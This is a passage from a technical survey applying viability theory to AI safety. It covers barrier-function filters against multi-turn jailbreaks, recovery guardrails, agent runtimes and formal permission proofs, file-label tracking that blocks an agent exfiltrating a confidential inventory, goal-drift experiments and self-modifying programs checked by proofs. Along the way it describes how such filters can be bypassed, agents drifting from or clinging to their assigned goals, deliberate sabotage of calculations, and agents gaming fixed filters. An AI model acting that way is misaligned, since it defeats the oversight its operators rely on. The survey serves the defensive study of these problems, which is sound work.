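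A second network gives a risk score s(x, u), the predicted probability that the response to query u will be unsafe minus the probability of the likeliest safe rating. GPT-4o supplied the ratings for training. The barrier takes the worst case over every reasonable next query:

φ(x) = max over u of s(x, u) + η,

where η is a safety margin. Here a negative value means safe. If φ(x) is negative, no reasonable next query can draw out a harmful response. In the terms used for the warehouse, the query is a disturbance, and the defender's only input is the choice to block it.

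A state with negative φ could still lead to one where an attack works. The invariance condition therefore requires that, at every turn, φ is negative and stays negative after any possible next query. This is stricter than requiring each response to be safe, just as the viability kernel is smaller than the constraint set.

Nobody can list all reasonable queries, so this maximum can't be computed. For training, Hu and colleagues assume that the queries in their recorded attacks are the worst possible ones, both for the current turn and for the next. The condition then reduces to two inequalities on recorded data, s(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) < −η and s(xₖ, uₖ₊₁) < −η. The loss penalises violations of both, but omits the second in the last three turns of each attack, when it may already be too late to keep the conversation safe.

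If a user thinks of a worse query than any in the recordings, the guarantee fails, since the maximum over a sample can only underestimate the true maximum. The stated assumption is also too weak for the conclusion. It makes each of two consecutive queries the worst choice given the other, but the two may still not be the worst pair. Suppose A and B are the only possible queries. Both have negative scores at the first turn, and A's is higher. At the second turn, the score is −0.1 after A then A, 0.2 after B then B, and −0.5 after a mixed pair. If the recorded queries are A and A, they satisfy the assumption and both inequalities, but a user who asks B twice gets past the barrier.

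In use, the filter scores the query that has just arrived and blocks it if s + η is zero or more, without computing the maximum. The table gives results for η = 0.001. Attack success is the average over three multi-turn attacks, and MT-Bench rates the quality of conversations from 1 to 10.

| Model | Attacks succeed (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64 → 22 | 7.8 → 7.8 | 8.00 → 7.59 |
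| GPT-4o | 63 → 21 | 0.4 → 2.6 | 9.35 → 8.77 |
| o1 | 50 → 19 | 3.9 → 5.7 | 9.22 → 8.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 → 7 | 5.2 → 7.4 | 9.14 → 8.61 |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | 43 → 12 | 7.8 → 9.6 | 7.96 → 7.42 |
| Phi-4 | 37 → 10 | 8.7 → 10.0 | 8.23 → 7.76 |

The filter works on models not used in its training and needs no access to their internals. It still reduced successful attacks when Hu and colleagues left two of the three attack methods out of the training data. But between 7 and 22% of attacks still succeeded, whereas an invariant set would have prevented them all.

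The choice of η has a large effect on MMLU scores. Llama-3-8b's score fell from 66.0 to 64.5% with η = 0, but to 46.7% with η = 0.001. Phi-4's score fell from 78.5 to 56.1% with η = 0.001. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to the filter blocking general-knowledge questions asked without any earlier conversation. Many exam questions must therefore score within 0.001 of the boundary, on a scale from −1 to 1.

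### Recovering instead of refusing

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) trains a guardrail, ReGuard, that replaces a dangerous action with one that leads back to safety. Refusal, which is usually harmless in a chatbot, would not stop a car that a model is steering towards an obstacle.

ReGuard's state is an encoding of the model's input and output text so far. The guardrail learns a Hamilton–Jacobi value function over these states. It allows an action if the action's estimated value is positive and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest estimated value.

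A shopping task shows why the guardrail has to look ahead. Suppose an assistant must bring a cart below $50 and can remove at most five items before checkout. The items cost $40, $30, $25, $20, $20, $18, $16 and $15, or $184 in total. Removing the five most expensive leaves $49. If the assistant removes the $15 item first, the lowest total it can then reach is $54. That removal makes failure unavoidable, although a check of the current total would show an improvement.

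Pandya and colleagues define failure as an outcome in the world, such as a collision or an overspent budget. A simulator reports these outcomes during training, so the specification doesn't depend on a classifier's classification of a text. This partly answers the objection about activations and meanings. But the value function is still a learned approximation, and nobody has checked it at every state.

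ReGuard is a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained by reinforcement learning. In a simulated driving task, it reached the goal safely in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A guardrail with direct access to the simulator's state succeeded in 85%. Without special training, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning succeeded in 40% and GPT-4o in 32%. ReGuard's monitor overestimated the chance of recovery, flagging only 56% of the actions after which its own fallback failed. In a shopping task, ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the untrained Llama-3.2-1B.

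The driving task also included a guardrail that stopped the model when it detected danger. This had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the crash, and it did not help the car reach its goal. Adding a separately trained recovery policy hardly improved the success rate. The monitor looked only one step ahead, so it often detected danger too late for the car to avoid a collision. ReGuard trains its monitor and fallback together, so it can intervene while the fallback still has time to work.

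In a third task, ReGuard could only give advice to a driver, played by Llama-3.1-8B. Its warnings cut failures from 55% to 25%. When the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, failures fell from 68% to 57%. The guardrail with access to the simulator supplied the right manoeuvre, so the test measured how well ReGuard could persuade the driver.

Pandya and colleagues note that many tasks lack a reliable simulator of harm. The consequences of bad medical advice, for example, are harder to simulate than a collision. They train each guardrail for one fixed specification, so a user with different limits may need a new guardrail.

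## Software agents whose actions pass through a runtime

When a language model works with files, databases and web services, an ordinary program called the *runtime* can sit between the model and its tools. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or updating a record, and the runtime accepts, changes or refuses it before it takes effect. The runtime deals with named files and recorded transactions, so an engineer can often write down the constraint set exactly, which nobody could do for the hidden states that BarrierSteer corrects.

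### The kernel of a runtime

Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, apply viability theory to this arrangement. In state x, the model may make any proposal a from a set P(x). The runtime sees the proposal and picks an intervention u from the set U(x, a) that it can carry out. A disturbance d follows, such as a server failing, and the system moves to the state F(x, a, u, d). Given a set C of states inside the constraint set K, the runtime can guarantee that the next state is in C from the states

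Pre(C) = {x ∈ K : for every a ∈ P(x), some u ∈ U(x, a), for every d ∈ D(x, a, u), F(x, a, u, d) ∈ C},

where D(x, a, u) contains the disturbances that the guarantee covers.

The quantifiers "for every, some, for every" follow the order of events. The runtime can choose its response based on the proposal, like the warehouse manager who ordered after counting the day's sales, but it has to act before the disturbance is known.

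Repeatedly deleting the states that fail this test, as for the car on the grid, leaves the viability kernel. The resulting guarantee holds regardless of the model's intentions or competence, as long as every proposal is in P(x) and the rest of the system model is correct.

### When forgetting removes every safe move

Suppose an agent books flights. It reserves a seat, the customer's payment either succeeds or fails, and the agent then proposes to close the booking. The runtime can commit the booking or roll it back, but it cannot wait, because the reservation is about to expire. The constraint is that customers get a ticket if and only if they have paid, so the only safe action is to commit if the payment succeeded and to roll back if it failed.

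If the runtime keeps no record of the payment, both histories lead to the same visible state, "pending". Committing is wrong after one history and rolling back is wrong after the other, so the first pass of the deletion algorithm removes "pending". If the runtime must also accept each new customer, the second pass removes the idle state, because the next booking leads to "pending", and the kernel is then empty. A runtime that records the payment has two pending states, each with a safe intervention, so the algorithm deletes nothing.

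Zhong and Zhu prove a general version of this. The kernel computed without the history contains only visible states that are safe after at least one history. It contains all such states exactly when, for each one and each proposal possible there, a single intervention works after every history that could have produced the proposal. Checking the histories in pairs is not enough. If the safe interventions after three histories are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, each pair of histories shares one, but no intervention is safe after all three.

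In their own example, the viability kernel becomes empty when the analysis leaves out the history, even though the history affects only what the model proposes. The example amounts to an agent connected to either a test database or a live one, with a runtime that can only accept proposals. An agent instructed to run tests always proposes loading sample data, which is safe only on the test database. An agent instructed to do billing always proposes charging customers, which is safe only on the live one. A testing agent on the test database can therefore run safely forever, and so can a billing agent on the live one. An analysis that leaves out the instructions has to allow for both proposals on both databases, so it rejects both states. This correctly rules out a billing agent on the test database, which would fail, but it also rules out the two safe combinations.

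### What a proposal reveals

A proposal also gives the runtime evidence about earlier events. Suppose the booking runtime still keeps no record of payments, but the model has seen the payment result in its conversation. If the model proposes "send the ticket" only after a successful payment and "report the failure" only after a failed one, the runtime can commit on the first proposal and roll back on the second.

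Seeing the proposal can never reduce what the runtime can guarantee, since the runtime can ignore it. Seeing it helps only if the proposal distinguishes histories that need different interventions. A proposal that includes the passenger's name and seat contains a lot of information, but none that helps the runtime decide whether to commit. The method also depends on P(x) being right. If the model might propose "send the ticket" even once after a failed payment, that proposal is again compatible with both histories, and the runtime has no safe response to it.

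If a runtime cannot determine the current state and history, it can keep a list of every combination still possible and choose an intervention that is safe for all of them. With N combinations there are up to 2^N − 1 such lists, about a million for N = 20 and a trillion for N = 40. Replacing the history with a language model's summary takes less computation, but Zhong and Zhu point out that the summary must preserve every distinction that affects future proposals or safe actions. A summary that recorded the flight and the passenger but left out the payment would make the kernel empty again.

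### Staying safe by stalling

If reservations never expired, the forgetful runtime could leave every booking pending. It would then satisfy the constraint forever, and no customer would ever get a ticket. Zhong and Zhu therefore compute a second set for progress. It starts from the goal states R₀ and grows:

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ together with every x in the kernel such that, for every proposal, some intervention leads into Rₙ whatever the disturbance.

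From any state in Rₙ, the task is guaranteed to finish within n steps. From a state that is in the kernel but in none of the sets Rₙ, the runtime can keep the system safe indefinitely but cannot guarantee that the task will finish. When the runtime sees only part of the state, a goal counts as reached only once the runtime can confirm it.

Zhong and Zhu tested this distinction with models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-4 families on 30 tasks, each of which required 2, 4 or 6 updates to a record. Two servers, A and B, can make the updates, but only one is in charge at a time, and sending an update to the other is a violation. Each update must take effect exactly once. A first attempt sometimes has no effect even though the server acknowledges it as usual, but a second attempt always works. The runtime can send an update to A, send it to B or hold it. They compared a full runtime with three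 runtimes that each lacked one resource.

| Runtime | Violations | Tasks finished | Confirmed as finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 of 428 | 428 | 428 |
| Cannot see which server is in charge | 0 of 428 | 0 | 0 |
| Can send updates only to A | 0 of 428 | 410 | 410 |
| Cannot check whether an update took effect | 0 of 428 | 410 | cannot be confirmed |

The full runtime never needed more than two attempts per update, as the theory predicts. The runtime that could not detect which server was in charge finished nothing, because holding was the only intervention that was safe in both cases. The runtime restricted to A usually succeeded but could not guarantee success, because B might take over at any time. The last runtime finished just as many tasks but could not determine which ones.

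These results mostly follow from the rules built into the four runtimes. Each model wrote its proposals once, without feedback, and all four runtimes replayed them. The choice of model made almost no difference, with 143, 143 and 142 valid episodes out of 150 for the three families. Zhong and Zhu state that the tests do not directly examine their result about forgotten histories.

Some of the published counts also conflict. The full runtime recorded 85 updates that failed silently on the first attempt. A runtime that never retries should leave a task unfinished whenever an update fails this way, but the last row shows only 18 unfinished tasks, which contained only 72 updates in total. The logical argument for each missing resource doesn't depend on these counts, but the success rates deserve some caution.

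The table also leaves out the 22 of 450 episodes in which a model made a proposal outside the permitted set and the guarantee no longer applied. If the chance of breaking some assumption is at most ε at each step, the chance of leaving the constraint set within H steps is at most Hε. As with the robots in random wind, this bound limits the risk only over a finite horizon.

### Estimating the distance to the boundary

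An agent can also become unsafe even if each action it proposes is allowed. For example, a single transfer of $4,800 may be normal, but five in a row to the same account suggest someone is evading a reporting limit. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes the Agent Viability Framework for such cases. The framework uses statistics on the agent's recent behaviour to estimate how close it is to the boundary of acceptable operation, instead of computing a kernel from a list of possible transitions.

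The runtime allows an action x if

S(x) ≥ U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x) + ε,

where S estimates the agent's capacity to act correctly, the next three terms estimate risks that no single action reveals, and ε is a safety margin. U measures how far the agent's behaviour has drifted from a reference period. SB measures whether decisions differ systematically between groups of people. RG measures the risk from a sequence of actions, such as the repeated transfers.

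The framework reduces the margin to a viability index between −1 and 1 and extrapolates its trend. If the index fell steadily from 0.6 to 0.5 over 10 operations, it would reach zero after another 50. This prediction assumes a roughly linear decline, so a sudden attack can make it far too optimistic. Marín and Chaudhary relate the prediction to the exit time in viability theory. They argue that predicting some tens of operations ahead would be useful, citing simulated workflows in which performance began to degrade after a median of 73 interactions.

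When the index deteriorates, a component called Autopilot may tighten the limits on the agent or stop it, but may not loosen them. Marín and Chaudhary prove that the viability kernel under these rules is never empty. The proof works because stopping always counts as admissible, just as a parked car is always in the kernel of the braking problem. It therefore does not show that the agent can keep working, which would require tighter limits to offset drift faster than it accumulates. They call this an operating hypothesis and leave it for later testing. Stopping can also do harm, as the expiring reservation shows.

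Marín and Chaudhary report no quantitative evaluation. They work through two attack scenarios mathematically and argue that the three risk terms cover a published set of eleven agent failures. Without measured rates of missed failures and false alarms, nobody can tell how closely the index follows the true distance to the boundary.

### Permissions as formulas

Permission policies allow much firmer conclusions, because they are written rules that a computer can analyse exactly. NVIDIA's OpenShell is an open-source runtime that isolates an agent in a sandbox and checks its outbound requests against a policy. During a long task, an agent may ask for permissions it did not have at the start. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) introduces a way to check such changes to the policy with Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a formula true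 or proves that none exist.

According to NVIDIA (2026), the policy prover checks whether a policy stays within a ceiling that the organisation has set. To express this as a formula, describe a request r by its properties, such as the program that sends it, the destination and the method. Let A(r) be true if the proposed policy allows r, and C(r) if the ceiling does. The solver then looks for a request that satisfies

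A(r) and not C(r).

Suppose the ceiling lets an agent read anything on a code-hosting site but write only to one project. To file a bug report in that project, the agent asks for permission to send any request to the site. The solver finds a request that breaks the ceiling, such as one that deletes a different project. If a reviewer narrows the permission to posting bug reports in the one project, no request satisfies the formula. This proves that the new policy is within the ceiling for every possible request, even if there are infinitely many. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes the same two outcomes, a proof or a concrete action that exceeds the boundary.

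If the first policy and every later change must pass this check, "the policy is within the ceiling" is an inductive invariant. An empty policy passes too, so someone still has to decide which permissions the task needs.

Solvers can also compare two policies. A new policy is more permissive than the old one if it allows some request that the old one refused and refuses nothing that the old one allowed. AWS offers such comparisons for policies in its Cedar language and states that a reported violation always corresponds to at least one real scenario. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, November 2026) explains that OpenShell is adopting Cedar partly because comparing its policies is *decidable*, meaning an algorithm can always settle the question. For harder formulas, a solver may run out of time without proving anything either way.

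Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents a similar Z3-based tool for another policy language. The paper motivates the tool by noting that AI agents now write policies themselves and may fit a policy so closely to the existing tests that it fails on other inputs. Attempting a proof over all inputs would expose such failures.

The proof covers only the policy features that the formula describes, and NVIDIA limits its claim to "modeled permissions". Proving that the runtime's code enforces the policy correctly is a separate software-verification problem. The ceiling can also permit too much. According to the documentation of *Policy Prover*, a separate tool that checks sandbox policies with Z3, the solver does not model runtime state. It can prove that a policy allows no connection to an unapproved site, but not that the agent will send only harmless data to an approved one.

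### The same command before and after a copy

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this limit matters. An agent is allowed to read a confidential inventory for local checks and to upload a status report to an outside site. It uploads the report, copies the inventory over the report file, then runs the same upload command again. The first upload is harmless, but the second leaks the inventory. A policy that checks only the current request has to allow both or refuse both, much as the booking runtime that kept no history had to treat both payments alike.

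Tether keeps a security label for every file. Copying the inventory also copies its "sensitive" label to the report, so the runtime blocks the second upload. The rule still works if the agent first passes the data through several temporary files, because each copy keeps the label. The runtime needs only the part of the history that affects which uploads are safe.

The text of a command often does not show which files it will touch, so Tether first runs it in a disposable layer over the file system, observes what it does and holds its network requests. It then makes the changes permanent or discards them. In terms of the predecessor operator, the runtime observes some of the action's effects before choosing whether to keep them. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data may have passed between them, which avoids missing a flow but blocks some harmless actions.

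Sistla and colleagues tested a single policy on two sets of realistic coding tasks. The policy blocked every attack whose actions Tether could trace, and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. They could also use the theorem prover Lean to prove that a policy has a given property, such as never allowing network access after the agent reads a sensitive file. These proofs rely on the operating system and the tracing software working correctly.

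Tether cannot track data in detail once it enters a database or a background process, although it can block such interactions altogether. It also cannot stop an attack that breaks no rule about data or privileges, such as an agent deliberately writing an error into a calculation in a file it is supposed to edit.

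## Writing a goal or an identity as a region of states

An agent can follow every rule about files and networks and still deliberately introduce an error into a calculation. Ruling this out requires a condition on the agent's goal. To prove "the agent keeps its goal" as an invariant, an engineer needs a state description that includes everything that can change the goal, a region G of states that count as having the goal, and a proof that every permitted change from a state in G leads to a state in G. Proving "it remains the same system" has the same requirements.

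For language-model agents, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a suitable state, made up of the model's parameters, its memory, its tools and the workflow connecting them. The survey calls for a safety check when the agent accepts an update and another when it uses the result. Specifying the region G is harder than specifying the state.

### Essential variables

In the mid-twentieth century, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby proposed that a system persists as long as a few measured quantities, its *essential variables*, stay within bounds. For an animal, these include body temperature and blood sugar. The animal can grow, learn and replace most of its cells and still be the same animal. Mathematically, the bounds define a constraint set that restricts only a few coordinates of the state.

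Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, apply this idea to the goals of language-model agents. They describe Ashby's *ultrastability* as two feedback loops. A fast inner loop keeps the state in the region, for instance by repeating the original task in the model's context. If violations persist, a slow outer loop revises the region itself, perhaps by reformulating the goal or asking a human. Unless something limits these revisions, an invariance claim is empty, because the region can be redrawn to include any state the system reaches.

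### An agent that can maintain itself

Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, uses a viability kernel to define an agent as a package that can maintain itself. The example is a small simulated system that moves around a ring. Its state includes its position, a bit that records damage, and a budget that limits which actions it can take. The system counts as an agent if its kernel is not empty, if a coarse description that omits the damage bit stays stable over time, and if its choices affect its later position.

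In one experiment, a state was safe if the system was undamaged and had at least one unit of budget. The kernel contained up to 56 states when the budget could cover repair, and none when noise could cause damage and repair used too much of the budget. In another experiment, removing the repair action reduced the kernel from 64 states to none. The results on stability are less consistent. Repair made the coarse description perfectly stable in one test, but in a comparison of several configurations, the system without repair scored better on stability than the full system.

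But if every move risks damage, the system can stay in the kernel only by repairing itself at every step. Tsiokos says that the paper offers no theory of goals, and that a system with a lot of control over its surroundings may still be aimless.

### When the system outgrows its state space

A region is a set of states of one particular system. When an agent gains a new tool, its state gains new coordinates, and the old region no longer classifies it. The best reply is to supply a map π that assigns an old state to each new one. The new region is then

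G_new = {x : π(x) ∈ G_old}.

In *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel compares such maps to the ones programmers write when they change a database's structure, and requires a map for every self-modification that affects a goal.

After the map defines G_new, someone still has to prove that the new system stays in that region and check that the region still expresses the goal. Suppose an agent must never send customer data outside the company, and email is its only channel. G_old contains the states in which no email has carried customer data. If the agent then gains a chat tool and π does not account for it, the agent can leak all the customer data by chat without leaving G_new.

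An agent can also keep its goal but lose track of what the goal applies to. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) calls this *binding drift* and distinguishes it from *commitment drift*, in which the goal disappears from the agent's context. An agent with binding drift might protect an obsolete customer table and leave the current one exposed.

### Histories and approved changes

Suppose two trading agents started with the goal of maximising profit and now minimise carbon emissions. The first changed because its owner gave it a new task, the second because a stream of critical emails gradually weakened its original goal. Only the second has drifted, even though both now behave identically.

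As with the booking runtime, the solution is to put the relevant history into the state. If the state includes a record of approved goals, G can contain only states where the current goal matches the latest entry. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) similarly requires an agent to keep an objective until it is completed, expires or is openly revised, and to record any revision as a new commitment. The agent must not be able to edit the record of approved goals, or it could approve its own drift.

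Broader ideas of identity require more history and more constraints. Natangelo holds that an agent remains the same interlocutor only if its memory, goals, self-correction, style and role persist together. An agent might be able to satisfy each constraint separately but not all at once, as with several barriers on one car. For example, an agent that must stand by its earlier statements and also correct its mistakes needs a rule for when to do each. Natangelo allows the agent to change its position if it says so and gives a reason. This test of identity is purely conceptual and sets no thresholds, so it doesn't yet define a region.

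### Keeping a goal without reaching it

Most goals are partly liveness properties, so an agent can retain the goal of curing a disease forever without running a single experiment.

Adding a deadline turns part of such a goal into a safety property. If the state includes a clock, "report a result within 30 days" becomes a region that the agent leaves if the deadline passes without a result. A goal that has no end can be given a repeating deadline. The kernel then contains only states from which the agent can meet every deadline, and for open-ended research, usually nobody can prove that any such state exists.

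*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) measured how far goal retention and success can differ in agents that built 3D browser games from scratch, which typically took hours and about a thousand model calls. A language model reviewed sampled operations from three of the four agents and judged that 96 to 100% still served the assigned goal. Yet the best agent scored 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether the game worked as specified.

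The same study illustrates the need to record approved changes. On the largest tasks, all of GPT-6.1 Sol's operations in the last quarter of a run served the goal, but only 91.4% followed its initial plan. Most of the others were work that had been approved after the agent wrote the plan. A region defined by the initial plan would have excluded that work.

### Measuring the wrong thing

Nobody can observe a goal directly, so G has to rely on a proxy, such as the text of the agent's instructions, its own statements or its choices in a test. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) warns that stated commitments can give false assurance about behaviour. It proposes a stricter test, which an agent whose underlying model has been replaced passes only if, on every dimension measured, the change in its behaviour is no larger than the variation between repeated runs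 of the same agent.

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested one proxy, the agent's written self-description. The description first told an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam changed it to favour quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories, and then restored the original text but kept the memories. A second model scored the agent's answers to five workplace problems, such as whether to approve an odd payment, on two scales from 1 to 7.

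| Self-description | Memories | Decisive style | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | none | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | none | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | accumulated | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Careful, restored | kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The *hysteresis ratio* is the share of the change that remained after the text was back to normal, here (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68. This agent would have passed a check that compared the description with the original.

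The experiment doesn't establish that the edited description caused the lasting change. The memories came from users who explicitly asked for fast answers with few caveats. Tallam never gave the same requests to an agent with the careful description, and that agent might have remembered them and become just as decisive. The test also used only one model and five tasks.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence that memories alter behaviour. It tested eight models with stored user preferences, such as impatience or thrift, in 105 scenarios where these should not have mattered. The models chose worse settings for their tool calls at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. A state that leaves out memory therefore contains too little information to specify a goal.

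Goertzel proposes a test that does not rely on what the agent says. The tester copies the system, deletes the explicit statement of the goal from the copy, and checks whether the rest of the system restores a goal with the same effect on behaviour. Repeating this with more damage shows how much the goal can survive. Goertzel has not yet reported results. The test would also measure only persistence, so a harmful goal could pass as easily as a good one.

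### Small steps and a fixed anchor

Even with a good measure, the result depends on which version the new one is compared with. Suppose 10,000 rules determine an agent's behaviour, and each update rewrites a random 1% of them. A *step-by-step check* accepts an update if the new version shares at least 99% of its rules with the previous one. Every update passes, but after 100 updates only about 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% of the original rules remain. If each update instead rewrites only rules that no earlier update changed, none remain.

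An *anchored check* instead compares each version with the original. With a threshold of 90%, the tenth update passes with 90.4% of the rules remaining (0.99¹⁰), and the eleventh fails with 89.5%. If the agent keeps its current version whenever an update fails, "at least 90% of the original rules" is an inductive invariant, so it holds after any number of updates. "Similar to the previous version" cannot be an inductive invariant because it describes a pair of versions, not a region of states.

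The gap can be even larger for *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) measures drift as the distance in embedding space between an agent's memory and a fixed reference record, an anchored measure. A common way to compare two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. A check that requires a cosine of at least 0.99 between successive versions allows a turn of up to 8.1° per update. If all the turns go in the same direction, the cosine with the original falls to about 0.01 after 11 updates. An anchored check that requires a cosine of at least 0.9 with the original would stop this drift at the fourth update.

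The anchored check also blocks legitimate learning. After ten updates, the agent in the first example has almost no room left for useful corrections. One remedy is to anchor only the rules that express the goal, which amounts to choosing essential variables. This works only if changes elsewhere cannot alter how the agent applies those rules. Another remedy is to set a new anchor after each human review. But if every review permits a further 10% change, ten reviews can leave only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original, so reviewers also need to compare the agent with versions older than the last anchor.

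Goertzel's alternative is to repair the goal between updates. Suppose a drift score starts at 0, each update adds 1 point, and each repair then removes 10% of the total. The score never exceeds 10. If each repair removes only half a point, the score grows without limit, although each step looks just as small. Repair still needs a reference for distinguishing damage from learning.

Every anchored method fails if updates can change the anchor or the measure of distance from it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses the term *evaluator drift* for a change in the criteria for judging updates.

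### Experiments on goal and identity drift

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that there is still no general criterion for goal drift. The most informative experiments avoid this problem by using a task whose goal actually corresponds to a region of states.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) ran a simulation in which a language model manages a portfolio with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. Each stock serves only one of these goals, so an agent that keeps its goal holds only the matching stocks. Emails and news stories push the agent towards the other goal. In a second setting, the agent first pursues the other goal as a temporary means and then has to switch back. The researchers ran each setting with 20 random seeds.

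All four models drifted under pressure when the prompt only stated the goal. With profit as the goal, their drift scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling them to ignore the competing goal removed most of this drift. In the second setting, three of the four drifted substantially despite that instruction, and they drifted more after longer temporary phases. They did so mainly by failing to sell stocks they already held. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the exception, showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs.

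Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models and 10 seeds. Over 30 steps of pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at almost zero drift. Each model then took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved even further from the goal, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to it. Most of these models stayed in the region if they started inside it but did not return to it from outside, and a control barrier function requires both. In a simulated emergency room, most models did recover, so the effect depends on the task.

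Menon and colleagues also changed the assigned goal after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, so they would have passed a test of persistence alone.

Bai and colleagues tested even newer models, which kept to their goals over much longer runs, but nobody was trying to divert them from those goals.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied identity by scoring how closely 23 models kept to their usual assistant manner during a long working session, on a scale from 0 to 3. The session was one of 57 they had collected, most of which were coding sessions. They copied it at several points, asked the model unrelated questions in each copy, such as which programming language it preferred, and then discarded the copy so that the questions could not affect the session. Seventeen of the 23 models scored at least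 0.3 points lower with the real session than with meaningless text of the same length.

This shift often appeared by the first point measured and did not grow steadily. One short reminder restored the usual manner in nearly all the models measured, although placebo tests suggest that the reminder's exact content may not matter much. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) cites similar evidence that identity drift depends mostly on the current input. Performance doesn't necessarily decline smoothly over long runs either. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes simulated vending businesses in which capable models usually made a profit but occasionally fell into a loop from which they rarely recovered.

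The example of 99% similarity per update therefore fits these sessions poorly. It better fits agents that store what they learn. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested such agents every 20 steps and found that attacks on them soon succeeded much more often. The success rate then levelled off, and no agent regained its initial level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety declined further.

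### Decay that no single action reveals

Barziankou argues that controllers, reward functions and safety filters cannot detect slow structural decay because they work by selecting actions, whereas viability and identity are properties of a long history. A system can therefore decay even though each action looks acceptable. Barziankou also argues that adding a measure of decay to the rewards or constraints makes matters worse, because the system optimises the measure and so masks the decay. Barziankou calls for a separate channel of observation that does not influence behaviour, but offers no algorithm for it. *PETRONUS™ and Cybernetics 2.5™. Technical Whitepaper* makes identity continuity the primary invariant but likewise proposes no algorithm.

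The charge of blindness is correct for a filter whose state leaves out the decay, like the robot software that assumed a new battery. But an engineer can add the decay to the state. Let D be the accumulated wear and w(x, u) the wear that input u causes in state x. Then

D(k+1) = D(k) + w(x(k), u(k)),

and D ≤ D_max is an ordinary constraint on the enlarged state (x, D). If the limit is 100 units and each action causes 1, a filter that looks at each action separately will allow the 101st, while one that tracks D will refuse it. If every possible action causes at least 1 unit and nothing reverses it, the viability kernel is empty. The computation then reveals in advance that the system cannot last. Tsiokos's damage bit and Goertzel's drift score both use this approach.

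Adding D to the state works only for kinds of decay that someone has thought to measure. A separate observer has the same limit. For example, an observer that tracked only SlothBot's battery charge would not have detected its faulty capacitors.

The concern about optimisation is harder to answer. An agent that learns to get past a fixed filter may find actions that cause wear without raising D, even though the filter itself does not optimise D. This is a good reason to keep some measurements out of training. Those measurements must still influence behaviour eventually, because they can protect the system only if they lead someone to stop or repair it.

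## Programs that rewrite themselves

The adaptive controllers described earlier adjust a few numbers inside a fixed program. A program that rewrites its own code can change anything, including the part that decides which changes to allow. Stating the property it must keep as a precise condition is already hard when that property is a goal. Once that is done, whether the property can be guaranteed forever depends mostly on what the program cannot rewrite.

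### Changes that come with a proof

Suppose a program drives the car that must stop before a wall, and can replace its own controller. To install a new controller, the program must give a separate *proof checker* a formal proof that the controller keeps the car in the viability kernel, d ≥ v²/2a. The checker allows the change only if every line of the proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines.

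If the first controller is safe, every later one is too, by induction. Each new controller takes over in a state it can handle, because the previous one kept the car in the same region. The inductive invariant is that the current controller has a valid proof and the checker is intact. The argument fails if a rewrite can alter the checker or if the axioms describe the brakes incorrectly.

Checking a proof is routine even when finding it takes great ingenuity, so a short, simple checker can supervise a far more capable program.

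Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* is a theoretical design from the early 2000s for a program that rewrites itself. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) summarises how it works. The machine runs a program for its task alongside a search for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, software and environment, and a utility function scores the outcomes. It rewrites itself only after proving that switching to the new code now has higher utility than continuing to search. This is a stricter test than beating the current code, since further searching might find a better rewrite. Schmidhuber's theorem shows that if the axioms are consistent, every such rewrite is globally optimal in this sense. The machine may also rewrite its proof searcher. It keeps a safety property only if the utility function penalises violations enough, or if the designer adds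 the property to what the machine must prove.

A checker that requires proofs rejects every safe change that nobody has proved safe, and some safe changes have no proof in the checker's proof system, T. For example, a controller might act just like an approved one but also examine one more possible proof in T every second, and drive into the wall if it ever finds a proof that 0 = 1. If T is consistent, there is no such proof and the controller is safe forever. But proving in T that the controller is safe would amount to proving in T that T is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out for any consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic.

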